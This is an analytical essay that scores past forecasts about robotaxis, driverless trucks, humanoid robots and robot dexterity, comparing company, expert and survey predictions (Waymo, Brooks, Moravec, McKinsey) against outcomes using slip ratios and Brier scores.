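Waymo's forecasts since 2024 are the best in the industry. For 2025 it promised Austin and Atlanta, and it opened both. For 2026 it promised Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, which would have taken it from five US cities to ten. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 at the start of September, after Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened, and Hong counted 15 at the end of October. (Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, made it 13 metropolitan areas on 1 September. The totals depend on where one city ends and the next begins.)

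These forecasts covered a few months, and the company making them already had the cars and the software and often had staff driving in the new city. They had little risk of being wrong, as did Hesai's forecast of its own lidar price.

Waymo made a riskier promise in *Accelerating our global growth* (2026), which announced a $16 billion funding round in February. eWeek's *Waymo Expanding to 20+ Cities in 2026, Including Tokyo and London* reported a plan to start service in more than 20 new cities that year, but the words it quotes are "laying the groundwork for ride-hailing operations in over 20 additional cities in 2026". Most readers in February would have expected open services, and Waymo will almost certainly miss the target on that reading. It served six metropolitan areas at the time and had added about nine by the end of October. If the promise was only to lay groundwork, Waymo could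 fairly claim to have met it, since it lists 15 more US cities as "up next" and is preparing for London and Tokyo.

Waymo also set a target of a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. The target was reasonable when Waymo set it, because weekly rides had grown from about 200,000 in early 2025 to 450,000 that December, and another year of growth at the same rate would have brought them to about a million. Growth has been far slower in 2026, and Sacra puts weekly rides at more than 500,000 in early November.

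California, the one state with detailed figures, shows part of the reason. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports a record 1,528,823 rides in September, or about 357,000 a week. July and August averaged only about 288,000 a week, in a summer when Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months. September was just 8% above the April peak.

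Herger raises the possibility in a headline of 4 million trips a month across the country, or about 920,000 a week, which would nearly meet the target. That is hard to believe, because each of the roughly 4,000 cars would have to complete 33 rides a day, compared with about 18 based on Sacra's figure.

Waymo's target for rides depends on its target for cars. Stumpf (2026) reports in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that Waymo wants 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026. At 125 rides per car per week, 8,000 cars would give a million rides a week. However, Waymo added only about 1,000 cars between February and October and would have to add 4,000 in the last ten weeks of the year. More cars may not bring proportionally more passengers. In California, Waymo drove 18% more miles in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides, and nearly half of those miles were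 driven without a passenger.

Waymo aims to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, as DiMauro (2026) first reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. The company has borrowed $5 billion, which will help pay for them.

### Zoox, the Chinese services and trucks

Amazon's Zoox carries passengers in Las Vegas and San Francisco in a vehicle without a steering wheel. At the start of 2026, the service covered small areas and rides were free.

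Early Chinese claims call for as much caution as American ones. Towards the end of 2020 AutoX announced driverless taxis in several cities, but Brooks found that only its own employees could take demonstration rides. Baidu began carrying paying passengers with no staff in the car in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022. It reported about 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, a scale similar to Waymo's. Ng's forecast of a "large number" of self-driving cars by 2019 and Wang Jing's forecast of three years were both too early, but Baidu, unlike Ford or Audi, did eventually deliver what was forecast.

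Driverless taxis arrived before driverless lorries, though for years many in the industry expected the reverse, since motorways have no pedestrians or traffic lights. Aurora, which took over Uber's self-driving unit, told investors in 2021 that it would launch driverless lorries by the end of 2023. It launched them between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, a slip ratio of about 1.5, and within weeks put an observer back in the cab at the lorry manufacturer's request. A loaded lorry at motorway speed needs a long distance to stop, so its sensors have to identify obstacles much further away than a city taxi's do. It also can't simply stop in its lane when its software fails to interpret a situation.

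### Is a car driverless if someone can help it?

Of the eighteen forecasts, the ones that count as hits under lenient scoring all depend on services that use remote assistance. Anyone who, like Brooks, thinks remote assistance disqualifies a service would score them all as misses.

The companies are partly responsible for this dispute. *The Future of Self-Driving Cars and Robotaxis* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025) quotes New York Times reporting that for years they avoided mentioning the remote help, and that "the illusion of complete autonomy" helped attract investors. In 2021 Brooks published a list of questions for reporters, including whether an employee was in the car, whether a second car was following it, and how many cars each remote worker watched. Waymo would not confirm at the time that each worker watched more than one car. A ratio of one to one would have meant that the company had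 only moved the driver to an office, so Brooks was right, on the evidence he had, not to count the service as driverless.

That objection became much weaker after Waymo reported that only about 70 agents were on duty for 3,000 cars. Brooks now argues instead that a Level 4 car is supposed to need no human help, and that a car that calls for help is "somewhat less than that". He adds that the companies don't advertise how often their cars call, "but it is believed to be every few miles".

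California's figures now allow a partial check. Hubbard reports 161,824 stops in the third quarter at which Waymo's remote staff helped a car. That is 4.9 per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles, and about 4 per 100 rides. On this measure, "every few miles" overstates the frequency by a factor of fifty or more.

The measure may miss a lot, though. The stops average about 73 an hour across the state, so four people could handle them all if each took three minutes. Waymo had 70 on duty. Either most of them are held in reserve for days with more problems, or they also answer many requests from cars that keep moving, which a count of stops would leave out.

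On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut spread across San Francisco and the traffic lights went dark. Drivers there must treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Three days later, Waymo explained in a statement that Brooks reprints that its cars are programmed to follow this rule and had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that they sometimes send requests for a person to confirm first. The outage produced "a concentrated spike in these requests" and then a backlog. Waiting cars blocked junctions, and Waymo eventually suspended the service.

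Requests for help from stopped cars can back up quickly. Suppose ten people can each answer one request a minute, or 600 an hour in total, and 100 arrive per hour on a normal day, so nobody waits. If a power cut raises the number to 900 an hour, the queue grows by 300 every hour, and after two hours a newly stopped car waits a full hour for an answer. Capacity for six times the usual demand isn't enough, because the power cut affects many cars at once. Staffing for the average is safe only when cars get stuck independently.

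The episode supports Waymo's claim that remote staff don't drive the cars, since a car that needed a remote driver could not have crossed a dark junction while that driver was busy elsewhere. It also supports Brooks's claim that the service can't run without people. Brooks also worries about an earthquake, when the phone network might fail and the helpers might have to look after themselves. The helpers also include gig workers, whom Waymo pays about $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

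SAE's definition of Level 4, which requires a car to reach a safe stop by itself if nobody answers its request for help, is a better test than the word "driverless". In the December 2025 blackout, Waymo's cars stopped and their passengers were presumably in little danger, but blocking a junction is not a very safe way to stop when fire engines may need to get through. Waymo can reduce this fault, and has since sent its cars an update with information about power cuts so that they request help less often. Brooks objects that this removes a safety check because the company can't staff it. Whether he is right depends on how often the people answering those requests had to overrule the car, and Waymo hasn't published that number.

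## Perception in other robots

Engineers were predicting dates for robot perception long before anyone promised a driverless taxi. Household and factory robots have a harder job than cars in one respect, because they have to touch objects rather than avoid them. Forecasts about these robots help show whether the errors in forecasts about cars came from something specific to cars.

### One summer for computer vision

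*The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) set out a plan for MIT's summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system". The plan was only slightly more modest than the version people often retell, in which a professor expected students to solve vision in one summer.

The software was to divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", describe each region, and then name the objects by matching them with stored descriptions. In July the scenes would contain only balls, cylinders and plain-faced bricks, none overlapping, against a uniform background. In August the group would move on to a battery and a cigarette packet with writing on it, then to tools and cups. Papert split the work into ten parts and assigned people to each. One program would find connected regions of constant colour or texture, and others would trace each outline and sort its pieces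 into straight lines and curves. The side of a cylinder would be described as a region bounded by two parallel lines and two parallel curves.

Some of the code existed by October, when Lamport (1966) documented his share of it in *Summer Vision Programs*. But computer vision still took up much of Minsky and Papert's *1968–1969 Progress Report* (1969), which covers some work up to February 1970. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1991) recalled in *The Universal Robot* that in the early 1970s the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. So robots still had trouble with the July scenes at least four years later.

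Recognizing the objects that Papert's memo scheduled for August took about half a century. *A Roadmap for US Robotics* (Computing Community Consortium, 2020) reports that the error rate on ImageNet, a standard test of naming what is in a photograph, fell from over 25% to under 2.5% in the decade before 2020, and puts the later figure at half the human error rate. Fifty years instead of two months is a slip ratio of about 300. The memo was a work plan, so it belongs with the goals, and its ratio should not be averaged with the others. It does show how much very able people underestimated the problem before they had tried it.

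### Moravec's robot generations

Moravec concluded that perceiving and acting are much harder than reasoning, and that people overlook this because everyone can do them. Even so, he later made forecasts with dates that proved too early.

In *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 article, Moravec estimated how much computing a robot needed and used the trend in computer power to predict when that much would be available. He estimated that the retina checks about a million small regions for edges or movement ten times a second. A program needs at least 100 instructions for each check, so matching a retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuitry, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take roughly 100 trillion instructions a second. A robot for simple chores would need only 5 billion, about as much as a lizard.

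Moravec forecast that by 2010 there would be human-sized mobile robots that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. If the forecast requires a working product, it has not yet come true, and its slip ratio is at least 2.4. If a demonstration is enough, the ratio is 2.3, because in April 2025 the startup Physical Intelligence showed wheeled robots with arms tidying unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms. In 1991 Moravec had forecast that the first such robots would appear between 2000 and 2010, and that some would cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. That forecast's slip ratio is at least 1.8.

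Desktop processors passed 5 billion instructions a second, a lizard's computing power by Moravec's estimate, several years before his forecast date of 2010, but robots did not gain a lizard's competence. Moravec had said it would count against his theory if some skills still eluded robots after their computers matched the whole human brain. This looks like a small case of that. He could fairly reply that cheap computing later made it possible to train neural networks for vision.

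Moravec's forecasts about vacuum cleaners did better. In slides for a talk from around the time of his *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), and on the same subject, he forecast simple home vacuum cleaners for about 2005. For 2010, he suggested one that would map the home, plan its own routes and empty its own dust. iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, started selling the Roomba in September 2002, for a slip ratio of about 0.35. The Roomba could arrive early because it had no map and bounced off the furniture. The first mass-market machine that mapped the home and emptied itself was probably the Roomba i7+ of 2018, for a ratio of 1.8.

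Moravec knew that products lag behind research robots because customers demand more reliability. By the late 1990s the best research robots could navigate office corridors for days, but industrial customers wanted six months without trouble. They rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs.

### Goals for 5, 10 and 15 years

Moravec based his forecasts on his own theory, whereas large groups of researchers wrote the US robotics roadmaps. The first roadmap came out in 2009, and new editions followed in 2013, 2016 and 2020 (Wright, *Robotics Roadmap for US Robotics*, 2020). The contributors set targets for 5, 10 and 15 years ahead, usually on condition that research funding continued. These are goals more than forecasts, but some are definite enough to test. The table lists three from *A Roadmap for U.S. Robotics* (2013) and two from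 the 2020 edition, with each deadline counted from the month of publication.

| Edition and due date | Goal | Result | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, due March 2018 | Cars that can drive in "any modern town or city" where the roads are well lit and marked | Miss, still open | At least 2.7 |
| 2013, due March 2018 | Robots that "recognize and locate and search for hundreds of objects in cluttered environments" | Hit for recognition; less clear for searching | At most 1 |
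| 2013, due March 2023 | Hands with ten or more joints capable of "limited dexterous manipulation" | Hit in a laboratory, October 2019 | 0.7 |
| 2020, due Sept 2025 | Cheap grippers that pick "novel rigid objects with planar faces from cluttered bins" almost as reliably as people | Probable hit; warehouses use such grippers | About 1 or less |
| 2020, due Sept 2025 | A legged robot that can walk on level ground "for at least five hours" | Hit, by the maker's figures for Unitree's four-legged B2 of 2023 | About 0.6 |

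These five forecasts were chosen because they can be tested, so four correct out of five doesn't show how often such forecasts are right in general. Still, the result is very different from the one for carmakers. The four correct forecasts were about what some robot can do somewhere. The incorrect one made a more general claim, using the word "any".

The correct forecasts are also less impressive on closer inspection. OpenAI's laboratory hand, trained in simulation to solve a Rubik's cube, succeeded in only 20% of physical trials. The 2020 contributors warned that a 5% mis-grasp rate is unacceptable in a home robot. A human warehouse packer makes about 500 grasps an hour, so a robot working at that speed with the same error rate would fumble 25 times an hour.

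UC San Diego announced in *New U.S. Robotics Roadmap calls for regulation, research and education* (2016) that advances in self-driving cars had "far outpaced the predictions" of the roadmap's 2013 edition. But that edition had called for cars that could drive in any modern town by 2018, a goal nobody has met even now. The researchers may have been thinking of a different chapter or comparing the goal with demonstrations.

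The most distant goals have barely come any closer. In 2013 the 15-year goal for robot hands, due in 2028, was touch sensors packed almost as densely as a human's and dexterous handling of whatever factory workers handle. In 2020 the 15-year goal was again a hand with nearly human touch and dexterity, which moved the due date to 2035.

The 2013 edition reports that planning and navigation had advanced since 2009 in ways the first roadmap did not anticipate. The early focus had been on robots in highly unstructured places, but the biggest change was the arrival of fleets of thousands of robots in warehouses and similar sites, where companies could arrange the surroundings to suit them.

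### Why hands need touch

Suppose a robot lifts a 300-gram glass between two fingertips. Friction has to carry the weight, *W*, and each finger can supply at most the friction coefficient, *μ*, times the force with which it presses, *N*. The glass stays put only if

*N* ≥ *W* ÷ (2*μ*)

The glass weighs about 2.9 newtons. Each finger must press with at least 2.9 newtons if the glass is dry and *μ* is 0.5, and with at least 7.4 if it is wet and *μ* falls to 0.2. Pressing much harder than necessary is safe with a steel mug but not with a wine glass or a strawberry. A camera doesn't measure friction or pressure, and the fingers hide where they touch the glass. People can judge how hard to grip because their skin senses the sideways pull of the load, called shear, and the faint vibrations when an object begins to slide.

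Falco, Marvel and Messina (2014), in *A Roadmap to Progress Measurement Science in Robot Dexterity and Manipulation*, call touch the primary sense for human dexterity. They cite experiments in which people without touch became far worse at manipulation, and sight made up for very little of the loss. The usual robot sensor of the time was a coarse pad that registered only force pressing straight into its surface. A robot with such a pad can't tell a full glass from an empty one. Falco and colleagues wanted sensors that also measured shear, vibration and temperature.

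In 2020 the Computing Community Consortium described commercial tactile sensors as "largely unchanged over the last decade", the same decade in which image recognition surpassed human performance. Vision researchers had huge collections of labelled photographs and cheap cameras from the phone industry, while touch researchers had no equivalent of either. Progress in computer vision was therefore the wrong trend to extrapolate from when forecasting dexterous robot hands.

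### Can a robot learn dexterity from video?

Several humanoid makers film people doing tasks and train neural networks on the recordings. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argued that this collects the wrong data. A video of someone turning a key records where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or what they feel when the key sticks. He added that speech and image recognition succeeded because engineers already had good ways to capture sound and pictures, and that nothing comparable exists for touch. The 2020 roadmap makes the milder point that performing an activity takes far more fine-grained information than recognising it.

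Brooks had already turned this view into a forecast in March 2025, when he wrote in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". The word "deployable" sensibly rules out laboratory demonstrations, but "pathetic" has no resolution criterion. A fair one might be whether a robot on sale can do most of a standard set of hand tasks at half a person's speed.

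Developers of robots that learn manipulation can reply that video only has to provide the initial training. 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026) reports that Tesla described an "Optimus Academy", named after its humanoid, at its December 2026 meeting. Robots there first learn from human data, then practise in simulation and in the real world. The practice would supply the information about contact that the video lacks. There is also evidence that some tasks need less touch than Brooks implies. Robohub's *RobustDexGrasp* (2025) describes a robot hand that learned by trial and error to grasp a wide variety of objects using a single camera.

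Grasping is the easier part, though. Turning a key or fastening a button means moving a held object against resistance, so the argument from friction applies fully. Practice helps only if the robot can sense the contact, and simulators have been poor at reproducing contact. Amazon also seems to think touch is worth paying for. In May 2025 it introduced Vulcan, a warehouse robot with force sensors, which it said could handle about 75% of the kinds of item in its warehouses. On present evidence, Brooks is probably right that video alone won't be enough. His forecast for 2036 is a much stronger claim, because it requires that nobody fixes the problem in ten years.

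### The dates for humanoid robots

Musk has been giving dates for Optimus since 2021. He qualified most of the early ones with "hopefully" or "may", so strictly speaking they count as goals rather than forecasts.

| Statement made | What Musk said | Due | What happened | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2021, Tesla's AI Day | A prototype, probably next year | End of 2022 | Shown in September 2022 | 0.8 |
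| Apr 2022, Texas factory opening | Production, hopefully next year | End of 2023 | Production line started in October 2026 | 2.6 |
| Apr 2024, earnings call | Tesla may sell it to outsiders by the end of next year | End of 2025 | Open | At least 1.5 |
| July 2024, post on X | High production for other companies, hopefully | End of 2026 | Not quite due; Tesla now expects outside deliveries around the end of 2027 | 1.4 if that date holds |

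As with driverless cars, the product was not ready on time, even though the demonstration was held on schedule. The demonstrations should also be interpreted with the same care, because when Optimus robots served drinks at the Cybercab launch in October 2024, people were helping to operate them remotely.

On 3 December 2026, Musk said that a useful Optimus made at scale should arrive around the fourth quarter of 2027, and that the robot could reach homes in about a year. Modern Robotics & A.I. notes that Tesla reports no revenue from Optimus so far. The forecast, like others, is still unresolved.

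| Due | Forecast or goal | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| Around Q4 2027 | A useful Optimus, made at scale | Musk, December 2026 |
| About December 2027 | Optimus in homes | Musk, December 2026 |
| March 2028 | Hands with nearly human touch, able to handle what factory workers handle | US roadmap, 2013 |
| 2028 | Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoids at work in a car plant in Georgia | Hyundai, January 2026 |
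| September 2030 | Cheap grippers more reliable than people, even with soft objects | US roadmap, 2020 |
| September 2035 | Humanoids that work by themselves in "completely unstructured" places | US roadmap, 2020 |
| January 2036 | Robot hands on the market still "pathetic" | Brooks, March 2025 |
| 2040 | A freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities | Moravec, 1999 |

Musk's two dates will be hard to score unless someone defines their terms now. Tesla designed its line in Fremont, California, for up to a million robots a year in the long run, but Musk didn't say it would reach that rate in 2027, so "at scale" could mean a few thousand robots or several hundred thousand. 凤凰网 reports that the first outside customers will use Optimus for dangerous or repetitive industrial work and that homes will come later, which seems to conflict with his forecast of robots in homes in about a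 year. A reasonable test for the first date is whether, by 31 December 2027, Tesla has built at least several thousand robots that do paid or productive work on most shifts without a remote operator. The second would require robots in ordinary households, not just employees' homes.

Brooks also forecast that walking humanoids will stay unsafe to be near unless someone invents new types of mechanical system. If Tesla puts Optimus into ordinary homes by the end of 2027 and it works safely beside people, he can still claim to be right by arguing that its mechanics are new.

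## Forecasts by independent experts, surveys and consultancies

Most of the forecasters scored so far had a product to sell or worked for somebody who did. Brooks, panels of engineers, AI researchers and consulting firms also gave dates for the same technology. Brooks has no driverless car to sell, though his company, Robust AI, makes warehouse robots. Many of the others were less independent than they sound, because most respondents to the best surveys worked in the industry.

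### Brooks's forecasts of January 2018

Brooks published his list because he thought the press and public expected far too much too soon. He wrote in the original post that people tend to underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after its first demonstrations. Besides "NET", he used "BY 2031" for an event he expected by that year, and "NIML" ("not in my lifetime") for one he did not expect before 2050, which begins just after his 95th birthday.

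The table covers his main forecasts about driverless cars. Under the plain reading, a taxi is driverless if it carries the public with nobody at the wheel, even if staff in an office can help it.

| Forecast | No earlier than | Brooks's marking | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | 2021 | Right, later "too optimistic" | Right |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Right | Right, unless Chandler counts as Phoenix |
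| Driverless package delivery in part of a major US city | 2023 | Right | Right, unless pizzas count as packages |
| Profitable garage where cars park themselves | 2023 | Right | Right |
| Lane where driverless cars communicate, drive closer together and go faster | 2024 | Right | Right |
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities, in cars that people also drive | 2025 | Right | Right |
| Major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027 | Right, marked early | Almost certainly right |
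| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Right, marked early | Almost certainly right |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | 2032 | "Hemming and hawing" | Wrong by about eight years |
| Driverless taxis on every street of Cambridgeport and Greenwich Village | 2035 | Open | Open |

(His July 2026 count of open forecasts leaves out the one for 2032, so he has evidently marked it. The category is an inference from his comments.)

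The forecast about taxis with fixed stops was bold, because only weeks earlier GM had promised a large driverless service by 2019. Waymo's small service in suburban Chandler opened less than three months before Brooks's date, but in January 2022 Brooks marked himself correct because a driverless taxi service still hadn't arrived "in any meaningful way". The delivery forecast is open to a similar objection, because in 2021 the startup Nuro began using a small driverless vehicle to deliver pizzas in part of Houston.

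If "no earlier than" meant 90% confidence, the nine settled or nearly settled forecasts average a Brier score of 0.10 on the plain reading. On the least favorable reading, which also counts Chandler and the pizzas as misses, the average is 0.28. The executives on the 2017 list scored 0.28 at best, on the most favorable reading of their forecasts.

Some of Brooks's points were easy to earn, though, because hardly anyone was trying to build the special lanes or the garage. Brooks had thought they were the quickest route to useful automation and expected others to agree. In 2022 he blamed his own "hubris" and asked whether he deserved any credit for predicting that something nobody was working on would take a while. Without the forecasts about the two lanes, the garage and the ban on human drivers, the plain score rises to 0.17 for the remaining five.

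In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) marked his 50-city forecast as correct in July, about 18 months early. He reasoned that Waymo would double from five cities to ten in 2026 and couldn't then quintuple in 2027. Waymo had 15 cities by the end of October, so it would need to slightly more than triple to reach 50. Brooks will almost certainly still be right, but his smaller margin is a good reason to wait until the forecast's date before scoring it.

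He has done worse when predicting that something would happen. He expected a major city to ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, and now says that this is "in grave danger". He forecast that robots that help elderly people out of bed, or carry parcels through the front door, would come no earlier than 2028, and declared these forecasts correct before that date because nobody had shown even a convincing demonstration. He also admits he was much too optimistic in 2018 about how soon anyone would fund the basic research.

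Brooks (2020) reported that none of his forecasts had yet proved too pessimistic, although one worried him. By January 2023 he counted 14 right and one too pessimistic, across cars, AI and spaceflight combined.

### Do remote helpers rescue the 2032 forecast?

Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024, eight years before the earliest date in Brooks's forecast. Brooks conceded that the service "looks and feels like" what he had described, but added that it was not what people had expected, because there were humans in the loop.

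A NET forecast normally has no slip ratio, but this one has an upper limit. Brooks forecast 2032 or later, so he allowed at least 14 years for something that took about 6.5, a ratio of at most 0.46. He overestimated the time by a factor of more than two, an error about as large as the carmakers' median error in the other direction.

Critics think Brooks escapes this result by redefining his terms. In a Hacker News thread on *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), the user sashank_1509 imagined that Waymo's cars needed help only once in 1,000 miles. Americans drive about 3.26 trillion miles a year, so a fully automated country would still need 3.26 billion interventions a year, and Brooks could still say the cars don't drive themselves. The user suspected that Brooks would keep claiming success until Waymo cut its cars off from the internet. Another user, rexreed, complained that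 "no earlier than" (NET) forecasts are too easy, since a forecast that something would happen no earlier than 2025 would still count as a success if it happened in 2060. A third user replied that the forecasts look bolder when compared with what executives were promising in 2017.

Brooks answers that people may be happy with Waymo's service, but companies promised cars that drive themselves, and Waymo's cars depend on customer agents, remote staff and gig workers.

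The written record partly supports Brooks. In a note dated January 2019, he required that nobody operate the car remotely, which would exclude remote driving but perhaps not remote advice. By January 2022 he was ruling out anyone "in the loop at a company office". He set this strict definition more than two years before the San Francisco opening, so he didn't invent it to discount that service. However, his original 2018 comment on this forecast used a different standard: what Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could do. He added the "hemming and hawing" category only in January 2025, in the scorecard where he first had to mark the San Francisco service (Brooks 2025).

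In July 2026 he relaxed the definition for the 50-city forecast to include services with remote helpers. This was generous because it made the forecast harder to get right. But using the relaxed definition there and the strict one for 2032 would make the results look cherry-picked.

Brooks's argument about cost is also weaker than it was. He points out that driverless taxis were attractive because they saved money on drivers, and that remote staff reduce that saving. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty and gave about 400,000 rides a week, or 2,400 an hour. At a hypothetical $30 an hour each, the agents would cost $2,100 an hour, or about 88 cents a ride. Cleaning, charging and rescuing cars add to that, but Waymo still avoids most of the cost of a driver's wage.

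Brooks's argument about "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off is stronger. His *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026) describes a Waymo that was supposed to take him home but left him somewhere else, despite more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) recounts how a driverless taxi froze in an intersection with him inside, in the path of an oncoming car. Still, most people who read the 2018 forecast would have said in 2024 that what it described had happened. The forecast should be recorded as a miss, with a note that Brooks disagrees.

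### What a panel of engineers expected in 2014

The most detailed early survey is in Underwood's *Automated, Connected, and Electric Vehicle Systems*, a University of Michigan study. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. Twenty panellists, mainly from the car industry, completed three rounds, estimating when each kind of system would reach the market.

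| System | Median | Middle half of answers | What happened | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow shuttle on a campus or in a pedestrian area | 2016 | 2015–2017 | On sale by then, often with an attendant | At most 1 |
| Freeway driving; human takes over when asked | 2018 | 2017–2019 | Honda, March 2021, in slow traffic only | At least 1.5 |
| Freeway driving; car can stop safely by itself | 2019 | 2018–2022 | Not on sale | At least 2.3 |
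| Trucks in close formation, drivers aboard | 2020 | 2019–2022 | Trials | At least 1.9 |
| City and freeway driving; human free to do other things | 2025 | 2024–2028 | Not on sale; Waymo's taxis added freeways in November 2025 | At least 1.1, or 1.0 counting Waymo |
| All roads, no human needed, as in a robot taxi | 2030 | 2025–2035 | Not due; Waymo's taxis since October 2020, in limited areas | Not yet informative, or 0.4 counting Waymo |

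The ratios are measured from mid-2014. On the strict reading, the median for the five forecasts whose dates have passed is at least 1.5, so these experts' forecasts were too early, but by less than those of most of the executives.

The panel also got the order wrong. It expected private cars to drive themselves on freeways first and driverless taxis to come last, and Underwood summarised the results as meaning that something like an automated taxi was at least 15 years away. The taxi arrived in six years, but the fail-safe freeway car still hasn't. The questionnaire treated a robot taxi as a Level 5 vehicle, able to go anywhere. But a taxi company can limit its service to one sunny suburb, which is easier than building a car whose owner may take it onto any freeway in the country.

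Agreement among the panel was a poor guide to accuracy. Underwood called the answers on truck formations "very tight", with half of them between 2019 and 2022, but that system never got beyond trials. If a panel is well calibrated, about half of all outcomes should fall within the middle half of its answers. In all three forecasts with medians from 2018 to 2020, the predicted event had not happened by the end of that range.

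More than 200 people at a conference in San Francisco and 157 at one in Detroit answered the same questions as the study's panel. The organisers had already shown them the panel's results, so their answers were hardly an independent check. The San Francisco medians matched the panel's or fell one or two years later.

A similar doubt applies to the "never" answers, which fell from nine in the first round to one in the third. Underwood took this as growing confidence in the technology. He may be right, but the Delphi method shows panellists how the others answered, and people who see that they are alone in a view often drop it. When University of Michigan-Dearborn's *The road ahead* (2014) announced the results, Underwood said he was surprised by how few panellists chose "never", but the announcement left out how many had chosen it in the first round.

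### Forecasts for 2035 and 2040

Other groups of experts chose dates so far off that their forecasts still can't be scored. In September 2012, IEEE, the engineers' professional association, announced that its expert members expected driverless vehicles to account for "up to 75 percent" of cars on the road by 2040. The Auto Channel's *Look Ma, No Hands! Driverless Vehicles* (2012) carries the announcement, which names three academics but gives no sample, question or median, so the forecast is only a few people's opinion. One of the academics, Alberto Broggi, had directed a project in which two driverless cars travelled 8,000 miles from Parma to Shanghai. He also thought that speed limits of 100 mph were "absolutely possible by 2040".

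"Up to 75 percent" covers any smaller share, so the forecast can hardly fail as worded. If it means about 75%, it already looks unlikely to come true. Assuming owners replace 6% of all cars each year, replacing 75% would take 12.5 years, so every new car would have to be driverless from about mid-2028.

According to Autocar Pro (2014), IEEE surveyed more than 200 people in the field that year, including students, and they expected mass-produced cars to have no steering wheels, pedals, horns or rear-view mirrors by 2035. Tesla's Cybercab fits part of that description, but Texas had only a little over a thousand at the end of 2026.

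Broader surveys of AI researchers have included a few questions on driving and robots. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers in 2016, all of whom had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. The median forecast for when machines could drive a truck better and more cheaply than people was 2027. Aurora's self-driving trucks make this look more reasonable than most forecasts of its time, but having an observer in the cab undercuts the savings, and one route doesn't show that machines could do the whole job.

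The same researchers predicted that a robot would be able to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee in 5.6 years, or by about the start of 2022. In late 2024 Physical Intelligence's robots could fold laundry, but far more slowly than that, so the slip ratio is at least 1.5. The researchers' forecast was too early even though they had little to gain from predicting an early date.

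### McKinsey's moving dates

The consultancy McKinsey has asked industry leaders three times for their expected dates for automated driving, so its surveys show how the forecasts slip. The respondents work on automated driving and McKinsey advises such companies, so the results are the industry's own view, given anonymously. *What's next for autonomous vehicles?* reports the 2021 survey, which had 75 respondents. *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* followed in 2023, and *Where to next?* reports the latest survey, from 2025.

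| Survey | Robotaxis at large scale | Level 4 in private cars | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2026 or later | Highways: 2024 or 2025 | 2026 or later |
| 2023 | 2030 (2029 in the next edition's account) | Cities: 2030 | 2028 to 2031 |
| 2025 | 2030 | Cities: 2032 | 2032 |

Only the forecast for private cars on highways has reached its predicted date. It was wrong, with a slip ratio of at least 1.2, measured from mid-2021. Respondents from start-ups were more optimistic than those from older companies.

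The number of years forecasters expect to wait is more revealing than the dates they give. In 2021 they put robotaxis at scale at least five years away. That estimate rose to six or seven years in 2023, then fell to five in 2025. They put private cars that drive themselves in cities seven years away in both 2023 and 2025. If a forecast date moves back one year every year, forecasters are in effect saying that the problem is far off, whatever date they give.

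Respondents have also lowered their expectations for automation in private cars. In 2023, 52% expected the mass market to move to Level 3 or above. In 2025, 39% did, and 49% expected the mass market in 2035 to centre on systems that a human still supervises. Their main explanation for the delays also changed, from regulation, which about 60% called the main bottleneck in 2021 and 2023, to high costs in 2025.

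It is hard to tell how wrong the robotaxi dates are because McKinsey's articles don't define "large scale". The 2025 edition reports more than 700,000 driverless rides a week in the US and China combined. If that counts as large scale, the 2021 forecast of 2026 could be considered right and the later ones too pessimistic. Respondents probably meant something closer to worldwide availability, but the average may combine answers based on different numbers.

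### Market forecasts

Consultancies and think tanks have made bolder forecasts about whole markets, often without a date or for a year when few people will check. A KPMG presentation (2012) has the heading "The market will want and be willing to pay for self-driving cars". The heading gives no price or year, so nobody can score the forecast.

In May 2017, James Arbib and Tony Seba of the think tank RethinkX forecast in *Rethinking Transportation 2020–2030* that by 2030 fleets of self-driving electric cars would provide 95% of the passenger miles Americans travel by road. They assumed that regulators would approve the cars around 2020. Waymo's California figures imply that its cars drove about 33 million miles there in the third quarter of 2026, including miles without passengers. California has roughly 70% of Waymo's rides, which suggests a national total of around 190 million miles a year,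 or 0.006% of US driving. Reaching 95% by the end of 2030 would take about 14 doublings in four years, or one every three and a half months, but Waymo's weekly rides haven't doubled in 2026.

RethinkX foresaw that driverless fleets would come before privately owned driverless cars, which the Michigan panel missed. But it wrongly assumed that millions of people would change how they travel almost as soon as the technology worked and the law allowed it.

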